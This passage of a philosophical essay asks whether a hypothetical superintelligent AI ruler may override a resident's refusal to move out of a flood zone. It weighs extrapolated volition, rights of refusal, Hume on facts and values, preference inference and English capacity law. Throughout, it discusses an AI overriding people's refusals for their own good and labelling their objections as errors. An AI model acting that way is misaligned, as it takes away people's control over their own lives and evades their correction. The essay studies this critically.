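Suppose the ruler says that a better-informed resident would choose to move, but the actual resident still refuses. For Yudkowsky, whether that refusal settles the matter depends on who is judging what the resident would want. In his example of a disagreement between humans, he thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at working out one another's wishes and too eager to interfere. He does not extend this rule to a superintelligence, since a genie would not be helping Fred if it granted him a deadly wish merely because he had told it to stop arguing.

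The genie example supports refusing to carry out a dangerous wish, but it doesn't support forcing something on Fred that he has refused, which is what the ruler would do to the resident. Yudkowsky himself suggests that a superintelligence should set a few background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. In medicine, Villiger cites Schwan, who goes further and suggests that a program trained on a patient's personal data might help to justify overruling a competent patient whose decision conflicts with their deeper commitments. Isaiah Berlin feared this kind of reasoning because rulers who speak for people's "real" selves can ignore what those people actually say.

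Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated future and approve or reject it. But he asks whether people from the past should have a veto over the future. He points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. On this argument, a person's horror at what their wiser self would choose may only show that they still have much to learn.

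How much a resident's refusal shows depends on how far the ruler has extrapolated from the resident's current wants. Yudkowsky defines a short-distance extrapolation as one that the person would readily agree with if someone explained it. If the ruler claims to have made only a small improvement and the resident still refuses after a full explanation, the refusal is strong evidence that the claim was wrong. With a long-distance extrapolation, the ruler expects the actual resident to refuse whether or not its verdict is sound, so a refusal is very weak evidence against the verdict.

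But the resident can also object to how the ruler constructed the ideal version of them. A calmer version might choose to move and a more loyal one might choose to stay, so someone has to decide which change is an improvement. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated. The ruler can't settle the matter by consulting the idealised resident, because it has to know which changes to make before it can work out who that is. Yudkowsky allows that different starting points might lead to different ideals, each best by its own standard. More intelligence would help the ruler work out where each starting point leads, but it would still need a reason to choose one. The actual resident's view of what would make them a better person is an obvious place to look for that reason.

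## The view that the right to object does not depend on knowing better

Suppose the ruler knows the resident's mind perfectly and is right that moving is worth 80 to them, but the resident still says no. On the view that people have standing, a right to have their objection count whether or not it is correct, the ruler may not move the resident, because the resident is the one refusing.

### Experts and bosses

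Much of the case for this view comes from work on democracy. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. He divides the case for epistocracy, or rule by the wise, into three claims: there are true standards for judging political decisions, a few people know those standards better than everyone else, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third, calling the inference from the first two to the third the expert/boss fallacy.

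His main comparison is with medicine, where patients have good reason to follow a doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. He also points out that anyone who thinks knowledge gives someone the right to rule must accept rule by whoever holds the true religion, even if they mistakenly reject that religion themselves.

Estlund holds instead that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but a false view can still be qualified. He argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Claims to expertise must also be acceptable to all qualified points of view,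 so being an expert isn't enough to justify someone's power if a qualified point of view could deny that expertise.

Human experts rarely pass this test. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers giving economists or graduates more political power, but objects that some citizens could reasonably doubt that these groups would rule better. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe a related objection, that people who know more may also have biases, perhaps unintended, that spoil their decisions. Villagers could have the same worry about an AI whose training they cannot inspect.

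A superintelligent ruler might do better than the economists. After fifty years of excellent flood forecasts, denying its forecasting skill might no longer be a qualified view. It would be much harder to prove to everyone that the ruler is wise about how people should live, because there is no equivalent of checking whether the street flooded. Estlund's test therefore protects the resident who says 50 more than it protects the woman next door who puts the flood risk at 0.1. But this protection depends on disagreement about the ruler's wisdom. Estlund leaves open whether some undemocratic form of rule could pass his test, and the ruler might pass it if everyone with a qualified view came to accept that it was wise about values too. An objection would need another basis to bind such a ruler.

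### Reports and rulings

One possible basis is the difference between a report and a ruling. When a spectator at a football match says that a player was offside, that is a report, which is either true or false. When the referee says so, it is also a ruling, and the goal doesn't count even if the referee was wrong.

The resident's "no" can report what the resident wants or refuse permission. The ruler may have better evidence about what the resident wants, but if the resident has refused permission, that evidence doesn't supply it. Philosophers call consent, refusal and promising exercises of normative powers, because people use them to change what others may or must do. A homeowner who says "come in" makes it permissible for a stranger to enter. If a neighbour has promised to help the resident, the resident can release the neighbour from the promise, but the ruler can't, even if it knows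 that the resident no longer needs the help.

For the same reason, a correct prediction that someone would consent is not their consent. A bride who made up her mind months ago still has to say "I do". Agentialists make a similar point, but their version relies on the possibility that the resident has not decided until they answer. A defender of standing can accept that the resident decided long ago and that the ruler knows it.

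People sometimes act on predicted consent. Paramedics do so when they treat an unconscious stranger, because the stranger cannot answer. That doesn't justify relying on a prediction when the person could answer, let alone when they have already refused.

In *On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging*, Räikkä (2020) makes a related argument about machines that read minds. Asserting something is an act, but what a scanner usually detects is brain activity. Räikkä argues that people who say it is raining don't usually also assert it silently in their minds, so even a very good scanner would usually have no silent assertion to detect.

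Räikkä draws on Richard Moran's account of how speakers give their hearers an assurance. When someone tells a friend that it is cold out, they take some responsibility for what the friend then believes. Someone who works out a person's plans from their habits may be just as certain as someone the person has told, but has received no assurance. An assurance can be given through any medium, and Räikkä allows that someone who could communicate only through a scanner could still make real assertions with it, because they would be using it intentionally.

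An assurance is not a permission or a promise. As Räikkä notes, someone who says they will go to Florence in the spring has not promised to go. If the ruler scanned the resident and found a settled wish to move, it would have neither their assurance nor their permission. It might need neither to predict what the resident will do, but on the standing view it needs their permission to remove them from their home.

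### Being overruled for one's own good

A ruler that lacks a resident's permission might claim that the resident has given it at some deeper level. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, warned against this argument. He distinguished negative freedom, which is being left alone by others, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. The idea of positive freedom can be misused because people can also be slaves to their passions, which suggests dividing a person into a rational "real" self and an unruly everyday one. A ruler can then coerce the everyday self and claim that the real self agreed. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if they were different as what they actually choose.

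Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, and may even give them more freedom. He objected to the further claim that they haven't been coerced at all. A ruler could therefore avoid this objection by telling the resident honestly, "You have refused, and I am moving you anyway because you will be better off." Berlin's warning removes one excuse for paternalism, but it doesn't show that paternalism is always wrong.

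He also discussed a stronger argument from Kant. If things are valuable only because people freely choose them, a ruler that overrides someone's choice has nothing more valuable to appeal to. This argument would rule out much more, but it depends on a disputed theory of value. The ruler could also reply that a resident who drowns will make no more choices.

Berlin saw that negative freedom is compatible with dictatorship if the dictator leaves people alone. Philip Pettit's republican freedom is not, because it requires that nobody has a power to interfere that the person affected cannot control. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains the idea with a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet. The friend promises to return it no sooner than 24 hours after the drinker asks. When the friend makes the drinker wait, the friend is interfering on the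 drinker's own terms, but imposing the same delay without regard to those terms would be domination, even if done out of kindness.

The resident could make a similar arrangement with the ruler by telling it, during a dry summer, to ignore anything they say once the water is rising. Moving them in a flood would then respect their earlier decision and override their later one. So a defender of standing also needs rules about which decision counts. Otherwise the ruler could choose between them after the fact and usually find one that suited it.

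Simpson thinks Pettit's standard for freedom is too demanding. He imagines a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable in India, drawing water from a shared well in a village where everyone now rejects the caste system. The villagers could still attack him if enough of them joined together, and only their moral convictions stop them. Simpson argues that Pettit's standard would therefore count the man as dominated. But everyone lives among people who could combine against them, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

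If so, a benevolent ruler might ask why people shouldn't depend on its virtue too. One possible answer comes from a test that Simpson takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which is whether one agent could interfere with a person simply by deciding to, with everyone else's will held fixed. A single villager could not successfully attack the man at the well unless others joined in, but an unchecked superintelligent ruler could move the resident without anyone else's cooperation. Simpson's objection makes Pettit's ideal harder to achieve, but it doesn't show that relying on one very powerful agent is no worse than relying on one's neighbours.

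### Wanting to make the decision

People also seem to care who makes a decision, apart from any theory of freedom. Bloom and Paul (2022), in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, tell a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she teaches decision-making for a living, so she should list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. She shouts, "For God's sake, this is serious!"

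Bloom and Paul point out that people happily use ratings, surveys and lists as information but dislike handing over an important decision entirely, whether to a formula, a coin or a wiser person. Bloom and Paul doubt that unreliability is the main reason, since people often think these methods are useful. They imagine a benevolent AI that picks the job most likely to make the economist happy and, for a small extra fee, turns down the other one for her. Both think people would be happier making such a choice themselves. Bloom thinks the economist would be satisfied if the AI gave her the numbers and left the choice to her, but Paul thinks she would also want to imagine each life for herself, which may be impossible if the job would change who she is.

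They agree that what people want from such decisions is an empirical question, and the joke is not strong evidence. Even good evidence that people want to decide would not show that they have a right to. Bloom and Paul acknowledge that it might be perverse to insist on choosing one's own books if a website reliably chose better ones.

The ruler should still take the resident's wish to stay into account. Moving scores 80 and staying scores 70, so if the resident would lose more than 10 points by being overruled, the ruler should leave them alone. But the ruler could then overrule anyone who minded less, such as a resident who would lose only 4 points. A right to refuse would protect that resident too.

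### The case for following whoever knows best

Under Joseph Raz's service conception of legitimate authority, obeying must help people do what they already have reason to do. The authority should base its orders on those reasons, and the orders normally bind anyone who would act on the reasons better by obeying than by deciding alone, even if that person hasn't consented. The resident has reasons to stay dry and to stay near their friends, and if obeying the ruler is the best way to act on them, the ruler meets Raz's main condition.

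Raz allowed that a government might have less authority over people who know more than it does, such as an expert pharmacologist on drug safety. Nobody would know more than a superintelligent ruler, so this exception would not apply to anyone.

The expert/boss objection applies here too. Suppose someone would retire much richer by doing whatever a brilliant investment adviser said. They would be foolish to ignore her, but she doesn't seem to have a right to their obedience. Stephen Darwall has made this kind of objection to Raz.

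Raz also added that authority doesn't extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, a condition that helps the resident. Choosing a spouse is a plausible example, and choosing whether to leave a lifelong home may be another. But someone has to decide which matters qualify, and if the ruler does so because it is the best judge of reasons, the resident's protection again depends on the ruler's judgment.

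Richard Arneson's instrumentalism gives people less basis for objecting. He argues that voting is a way of exercising power over others, and that nobody has a right to such power unless the arrangement that grants it produces good results. Jason Brennan also wants to restrict political power, but he replies to Estlund differently, in a passage Bryan Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan denies that expertise alone justifies giving someone power over others. He holds instead that incompetence can disqualify people from having it, much as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence.

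These arguments are strong when villagers vote to demolish an embankment that protects everyone. They are much weaker against a resident who refuses to leave home, at least when nobody will have to rescue them, because the refusal gives the resident no power over others. To overrule the refusal, an instrumentalist would have to hold that even people's control over their own lives must be justified by good results. Results may also depend on who decides. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund hasn't blocked every case for rule by the wise, but adds that different procedures may make different options feasible. For example, villagers might volunteer to build an embankment they had chosen but refuse to build the same one under orders.

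Estlund doesn't think every refusal is binding either. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses to take orders. Estlund argues that this refusal is wrong, so the passenger is bound as if they had consented, which he calls normative consent. A superintelligent ruler might try to extend the idea by arguing that it would be wrong to refuse the best available decision-maker. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent cannot establish political authority, but that if it could, it would favour whichever procedures make better decisions, not democratic ones. The resident's best reply is that refusing to move wrongs nobody when only their own life is at risk, so normative consent doesn't apply.

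### What it costs to let people be wrong

The harm done by a binding right to refuse grows as the ruler learns more. In the earlier case, the ruler was still about 84 per cent sure after a refusal that moving was better. If it honours 1,000 such refusals, about 839 residents end up 10 points worse off each and about 161 avoid a loss of 20 each, for a net loss of about 5,200 points. If the ruler knew everyone's mind perfectly, it could pick out the 839 mistaken refusals. Residents would lose 8,390 points if it honoured those, with no correct refusals to offset the loss.

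Some of the 839 may also drown. A defender of standing can ask the ruler to explain the danger, offer help and keep trying to persuade people. But if persuasion fails, the defender has to either accept deaths the ruler could have prevented or allow an exception for grave danger. That exception might be reasonable, but it would remove the right in some of the cases where the ruler and the resident have the most to disagree about.

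The view also protects refusals based on disagreement about facts, not just those based on values. The woman next door is refusing to leave too, and her refusal is as much hers as the resident's is. She can't require the ruler to use her figure of 0.1 when it plans for the village. But if the right to refuse depends on who is refusing, she keeps it even if her reason is bad. The ruler might insist that she hear the evidence first, much as mental capacity law tests whether people can understand what they are refusing. If she understands the evidence and still won't leave, she has the same claim to be left alone as the resident.

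On this view, the ruler may win the arguments about the flood and about what moving is worth and still be bound by both refusals. The resident could concede that moving is worth 80 and still refuse to go. But by Pettit's standard, people would remain under the ruler's power if it respected their right to refuse only because it chose to. They would also need a way to stop it from acting after they refused.

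## Whether objections about values can be separated from objections about facts

If people have a right to refuse whether their objection is about facts or values, nobody has to work out which kind it is. But if people have authority over what they want and the ruler has authority over facts, such as a flood forecast, someone has to tell the two kinds of objection apart. If every objection about values were really an objection about facts, a ruler that won every argument about facts would also win every argument about values.

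### Hume on passion and belief

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the best-known argument for a clean separation. He argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, whereas a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, represents nothing. Being angry, on this view, is a state like being thirsty or tall. A passion is therefore open to rational criticism only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve their end. Even then, Hume thought, the mistake is in the judgment, not the passion.

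Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. The resident could therefore agree that they would be better off on the new estate and still want to stay, without reasoning badly. Hume thought such preferences could still be criticized in other ways, since people can detest Nero for murdering his mother even if Nero had all his facts right. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, complains that readers often caricature Hume's remark that reason is the "slave of the passions" as meaning that reason is powerless.

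In fact Hume's two exceptions leave reason plenty to do, because so many desires rest on beliefs. His own example is a fruit that someone wants because they think it is delicious. Once they learn that it isn't, they stop wanting it. The resident's objection might go the same way. Suppose the ruler asks why moving is worth only 50, and the resident answers that the neighbours won't be there. That is a forecast. If *q* is the chance that the neighbours will move to the same estate, and the resident values moving at 85 with them and 45 without them, then

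value of moving = 85*q* + 45(1 − *q*)

The resident thinks *q* is 1/8, which gives 50. The ruler has spoken to the neighbours and thinks *q* is 7/8, which gives 80. The 30-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about the neighbours' plans. The figure for almost any outcome can contain a hidden forecast in this way, because a word like "moving" covers many possible futures.

The ruler can then ask why moving without the neighbours is worth only 45. If the resident says that the neighbours would help after a fall, the ruler can point out that the estate has a warden. If the resident expects to be lonely, the ruler can show how quickly people on similar estates made friends. Most answers contain a factual claim that the ruler can check, and a superintelligence could always ask another question.

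The resident will eventually run out of answers, though. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Hume concludes that the chain of reasons has to stop at something people want for its own sake. For the resident, it might stop at "I want to live among these people."

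How much Hume's argument helps the resident depends on what the resident ultimately wants. If it is company, the ruler may be able to show that the estate offers more of it, and the objection fails even though nobody has questioned that goal. If it is the company of these particular people, evidence about friendly strangers is irrelevant. So Hume's argument guarantees that some value will remain once all the facts are settled, but not that this value will favour staying.

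Hume also assumed that a passion gives way as soon as a person sees their mistake, but a person may know that flying is safer than driving and still be terrified of planes. The ruler could treat this fear as left over from a false belief, or as something that makes flying bad for that person, whatever caused the fear. Hume's account doesn't settle which the ruler should do.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

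The resident might object that it would be cruel to break up the street. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue that facts and values are entangled. The word can help a historian explain why a king's subjects rebelled, or a parent condemn a teacher. Philosophers call such words "thick", unlike "thin" words such as "good", which evaluate without describing much. Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be divided into a neutral description and a separate note of disapproval. He thought that someone who couldn't see what was bad about cruelty would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

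Hume separated the facts of ingratitude from the blame people attach to it. The facts are that one person shows another goodwill and does them favours, and gets indifference or ill will in return. Hume argued that someone using reason alone would never find the blame among these facts, because the blame comes from the feelings of whoever considers them as a whole. A Humean can likewise divide cruelty into a fact, that someone knowingly inflicts suffering, and a feeling, people's horror at it.

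Putnam's point about new cases may matter less for a superintelligence than for a human outsider. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that language models, having learned from human text, can often use evaluative adjectives in the right contexts. A ruler might similarly predict what the villagers would call cruel without sharing their horror. This would show that the ruler could apply the word without separating its descriptive and evaluative parts, but not that the two can be neatly separated.

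The practical difficulty is that an objection such as "this is cruel" can be disputed on both facts and values. If the resident wrongly thinks the order will house married couples in separate buildings, the ruler can correct them. But suppose they agree on everything that will happen, and the ruler says the order isn't cruel because most people settle in within a year. The resident replies that a lonely year is cruel to someone of ninety. More data about how people settle in would not end that disagreement, and the ruler would still owe the resident a reply about whether such a year is cruel.

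### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a preference, which only ranks options, contains too little information to represent what people value. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and an AI that doesn't know those reasons is unlikely to predict which new options they would endorse. Two villagers might both value moving at 50, one because of his neighbours and the other because her husband is buried in the churchyard. If the ruler offers to move the whole street together, he may accept and she may still refuse. A ruler that recorded only the two 50s would not predict this, and wouldn't know which facts were relevant to either of them.

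Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, though they accept that people don't always go through all three. People first evaluate their options under separate headings, such as safety and friendship. Where they can, they then "commensurate" these evaluations, or weigh them against one another, and finally they choose. These stages give a finer way to sort objections. "I would be lonely on the estate" belongs to the first stage, and evidence bears heavily on it. "I would rather risk a flood than be lonely" belongs to the weighing, and the resident can say it even when everyone agrees on the facts. A value objection is hardest to turn into a factual one when it concerns the weighing.

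### Inconsistent preferences

Many philosophers and economists think that inconsistent preferences can be irrational even if they involve no false belief. Suppose the resident prefers the village to the new estate because of the neighbours, the estate to a flat in town because it has gardens, and the flat to the village because it is dry. Starting in the village, they pay £100 to move to the flat, £100 to move to the estate, and £100 to return to the village. They have followed their preferences at every step, but end up where they started with £300 less. Philosophers use such examples, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences cannot run in a circle.

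A Humean can agree that the resident has a reason to change something, since they presumably want to keep the £300. But dropping any one of the three preferences would break the circle, and the argument gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

| Preference the resident gives up | Ranking that remains | Where they should live |
|---|---|---|
| Village over estate | Estate, flat, village | The estate |
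| Flat over village | Village, estate, flat | The village |
| Estate over flat | Flat, village, estate | The flat |

All three rankings are consistent, and each puts a different home first. The ruler can point out that the preferences are circular, but it can't use consistency to justify choosing the estate.

A more ambitious argument holds that people who cannot rank two options are irrational because they can be led into losing money. Suppose the resident cannot rank the village and the estate, but prefers the village to the village with £100 less. They might swap the village for the estate and then pay £100 to swap back, because neither trade goes against a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a reply by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that people can avoid such losses by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. A resident who had swapped the village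 for the estate would then refuse to pay to swap back. People are therefore not irrational just because they cannot rank two homes, and the ruler has no justification for completing their ranking for them.

### Whether values can be true or false

Moral realists hold that some claims about what is valuable are true regardless of how anyone feels. If so, a superior reasoner might know more about value, just as it knows more about the physical world. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and how much it will hurt. His preference seems plainly irrational, yet he has no false beliefs about the pain and has not chosen an ineffective way to get what he wants.

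Hume challenged his realist opponents to say where the extra fact was. He pointed out that Euclid explained all the properties of the circle without mentioning its beauty, which depends on the mind of the person looking at it. He added that if wrongness were only a matter of relations between things, a young tree that outgrew and killed its parent would be as guilty as Nero. Realists can answer the tree example fairly easily, since Nero knew what he was doing. Humeans have more difficulty with Parfit's man. They can explain why he seems irrational by saying that nobody shares his indifference, but that doesn't show that he is merely unusual.

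However, few people object to a ruler's decisions for reasons as strange as his, and realism would help the ruler less than it appears to. If the ruler answers a value objection by saying that the resident's values are false, it is now claiming that the resident ought to value something else, rather than denying that it misread those values. Like a ruler that scores welfare instead of preference, it has to justify the change.

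A superintelligent ruler's skill at calculation would not be evidence that it knew the true values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but not where they should come from. A superintelligence might also be an excellent moral philosopher, but it would have to show this separately.

### One refusal, two explanations

Even if facts and values are distinct, the ruler still has to find out whether a refusal comes from a disagreement about facts or about values. The woman next door puts the flood risk at 0.1. At that risk, staying is worth 90 to her and moving 80, so she refuses to move. The resident accepts the risk of 0.3 but also refuses, because staying is still worth 70 to him and moving only 50. A ruler that saw only the refusals could not tell that hers came from an error it should correct and his from a value it should respect.

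Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this kind of ambiguity. They consider a machine that tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. They divide the source of the behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and blunders. The machine knows the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

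*p*(*R*) = π

Every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because for any *R* there is some planner that turns it into that behaviour, even if only one that ignores *R* and always produces π. The resident may want to stay and be good at getting what they want, or may want to leave and be very bad at it. Watching them for longer would not help, because the result already assumes that the machine can predict everything they will do.

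Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this test to explanations of a person's behavior, each of which pairs what the person wants with a planner, the process that turns those wants into actions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the pair, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, including every apparent mistake. In a third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst option. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, with both the wants and the planner reversed, so it predicts the same behavior.

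Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the sensible explanation of human behavior is longer than the absurd ones. It has to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Their theorem separates wants from planning, not values from beliefs, but one of their examples closely resembles the flood case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Two opposite sets of wants and beliefs could explain why she stays in. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them.

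The ruler could try to separate belief from value by offering bets. Someone who puts the flood risk at 0.1 should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the river doesn't flood, while someone who puts it at 0.3 should pay only up to 70 cents. But this assumes that a dollar matters equally to them whether or not the river floods. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1, but would need money nearly four times as badly after a flood, would also pay only up to 70 cents. The ruler might instead look inside the resident's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the details of a person's reasoning could reveal what that person wants, but only to an observer who already knew what each part of the reasoning represented.

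The ruler could ask people whether they object to its facts or its values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. Speech is also behaviour, so the ruler has to assume that someone who says "I accept your estimate and I still don't want to go" is giving a true report. That is a good assumption, and people make it all the time. Since people often agree about one another's motives, they must share some of these assumptions. One candidate is Davidson's presumption that people are right about what they currently want.

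Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose another approach, resource rationality, which they think may avoid the problem. It treats people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, so a choice made after long thought counts as better evidence of what they want than a snap decision. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply.

The theorem implies that intelligence and data are not enough to work out what the resident wants, because the ruler also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. If its designers gave it a poor one, it could predict the resident perfectly and still misclassify his refusal, treating an objection about values as one about facts, or the reverse. The theorem does not rule out knowing what he wants.

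### How English law draws the line

Judges in England already have to decide whether a refusal reflects a person's values or a failure to grasp the facts. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions, and those who do may refuse treatment even if they will die without it. To overcome this presumption, a hospital must show that the patient probably cannot do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. It must also show that an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. The Act forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice, so in effect a court may examine how patients handle the facts without judging their values.

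39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012) describes a case much like the resident's, in which officials had placed an 82-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia in a nursing home. CASCAIDr's *KK v STCC* (2017) reports that the home treated her well, but she wanted to go back to her bungalow. The judge found her clear and realistic, and held that she could decide for herself where to live.

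*Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (MacDonald, 2015) was a harder case. C, a woman of about 50, had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and was refusing dialysis. One of her doctors put her chance of recovering kidney function at 85 to 95 per cent, though he accepted that it was falling with time. Her daughters said that she had always lived for her looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle, and that she believed she had lost all of it.

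Two psychiatrists concluded that C could not weigh her good prognosis, because she kept dismissing it. A third thought she could make the decision. MacDonald found from her medical records that the news had been less consistently good than the two psychiatrists supposed. The day before one refusal, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how far she would recover. At other times she had said she knew she could get better and didn't want to. MacDonald held that giving a fact no weight does not show that a person is unable to weigh it, and that people may decide for themselves how much weight to give it. C could refuse, although he expected her reasons to alarm and possibly horrify many people. Her doctors could still try to change her mind.

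MacDonald treated C's position as a value, whereas the psychiatrists had treated it as a factual error. He called the case finely balanced, and C had said things that supported both readings.

Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare mitochondrial disease, rejected her doctors' factual claim that she was close to death. She wanted to try an experimental treatment abroad. The trial judge ruled that she lacked capacity because she could not use or weigh information she didn't believe. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2024, after her death. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who took part in the appeal, explains that disbelief may be a sign that someone cannot understand or weigh information, but does not prove it. Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) notes that she had the right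 to choose even though her doctors now appear to have been right about her illness.

So English law protects refusals based on mistakes as well as those based on values, provided that the person is able to decide. This is close to the view that people have standing, and the woman next door would probably benefit from it as much as the resident. But the problem of sorting the two kinds of refusal returns whenever a court has to decide whether someone is unable to weigh the facts or merely weighs them strangely.

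Objections about values are hardest to separate from objections about facts in cases of anorexia. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), the judge, Peter Jackson, found that a 32-year-old woman who was refusing to eat could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating because of her obsessive fear of gaining weight. He allowed doctors to feed her by force. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia who understood the facts and reasoned well. Some of them cared more about being thin than about staying alive. Tan's group suggested that such "pathological values" might undermine a person's ability to decide, which would treat the values themselves as symptoms of the illness.

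After an earlier diagnosis of breast cancer, C had also refused a medicine because it made her fat, and nobody seems to have questioned her capacity. There are reasonable grounds for treating the anorexia cases differently. Starvation can itself affect thinking, and many people who recover are glad that somebody intervened. C's values were much older than her illness, and she could still respond to reasons, since she had once agreed to dialysis after an hour's talk about her condition and her chances. Evidence bears on all of these differences. But a martyr may be just as immovable as someone with anorexia, and few people would call the martyr's faith a symptom. At some point, whoever classifies these cases has to judge what a healthy mind could care about that much.

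Even after finding that a person lacks capacity, a court must consider the person's values when it decides what is in their best interests. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025) describes a case in which continued treatment was in the best interests of a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, even though the patient's condition looked medically hopeless. Likewise, a ruler with good grounds to call a refusal irrational could still be required to consider what the person cared about.

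### Who classifies the objection

If the ruler sorts the objections to its own decisions, it can dismiss any of them by calling it a factual error or a symptom. It can do this honestly, because a confident ruler will already attribute most refusals to error. A review that considered only new evidence, such as the three kinds that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, would then never consider the resident's real complaint. The label also affects what the ruler does next. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them.

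A neutral expert would not entirely solve the problem, because people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any division of someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes also contains information about whoever made it. One of C's psychiatrists similarly admitted to the court that no validated test establishes what a normal personality is, which makes it hard to tell a disorder from a very strong character.

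The courts' methods are still worth copying. The hospital that wanted to override C had to prove its case to a judge who did not work for it. Villagers could likewise require the ruler to prove its case whenever it blamed a refusal on a mistake, though a human judge would probably need help from another AI system with no stake in the order.

People who object can also help classify their own objections. The judge could ask, "Suppose the flood risk really is 0.3 and your neighbours really are moving to the estate. Would you still refuse?" If the woman next door says she would leave, her objection was about the facts, whereas if the resident says he would stay, his is about what he values. They can answer without believing the ruler's forecast, so the question separates the two objections even when the ruler has persuaded no one.

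But people do not always know what they would do in imaginary circumstances, and the question would not help with E, who would presumably have kept refusing food whatever the facts. An agentialist would add that the resident may be making up his mind as he answers, which is a reason to give him time.

Researchers could test whether this distinction is clear enough to use by giving several panels the same refusals, along with each person's answers to such questions, and asking them to label each refusal a mistake or a difference in values. The panels would not know which label would help the ruler. If they mostly agreed, the distinction would be usable even though philosophers cannot define it exactly. If they called a refusal a mistake mainly when they themselves would have moved, they would be inferring error from an unwise choice, which the Mental Capacity Act forbids. The split among C's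 psychiatrists suggests that panels would disagree about the hardest cases. But court cases are unusually hard, so we can infer little from them about how often people would disagree over an ordinary refusal to leave home.

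## How well people know their own preferences and how well machines predict them

When a ruler blames a refusal on a mistake, psychologists can partly test that claim. They have spent decades looking for errors in people's accounts of themselves, and computer scientists now measure how well software predicts an individual's answers. If people often misjudge what they want and machines rarely misjudge it, the ruler's figure of 80 deserves more credit than the resident's 50.

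### The reasons people give

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its small experiments, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word association test. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent, and across eight such cues the rate of the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

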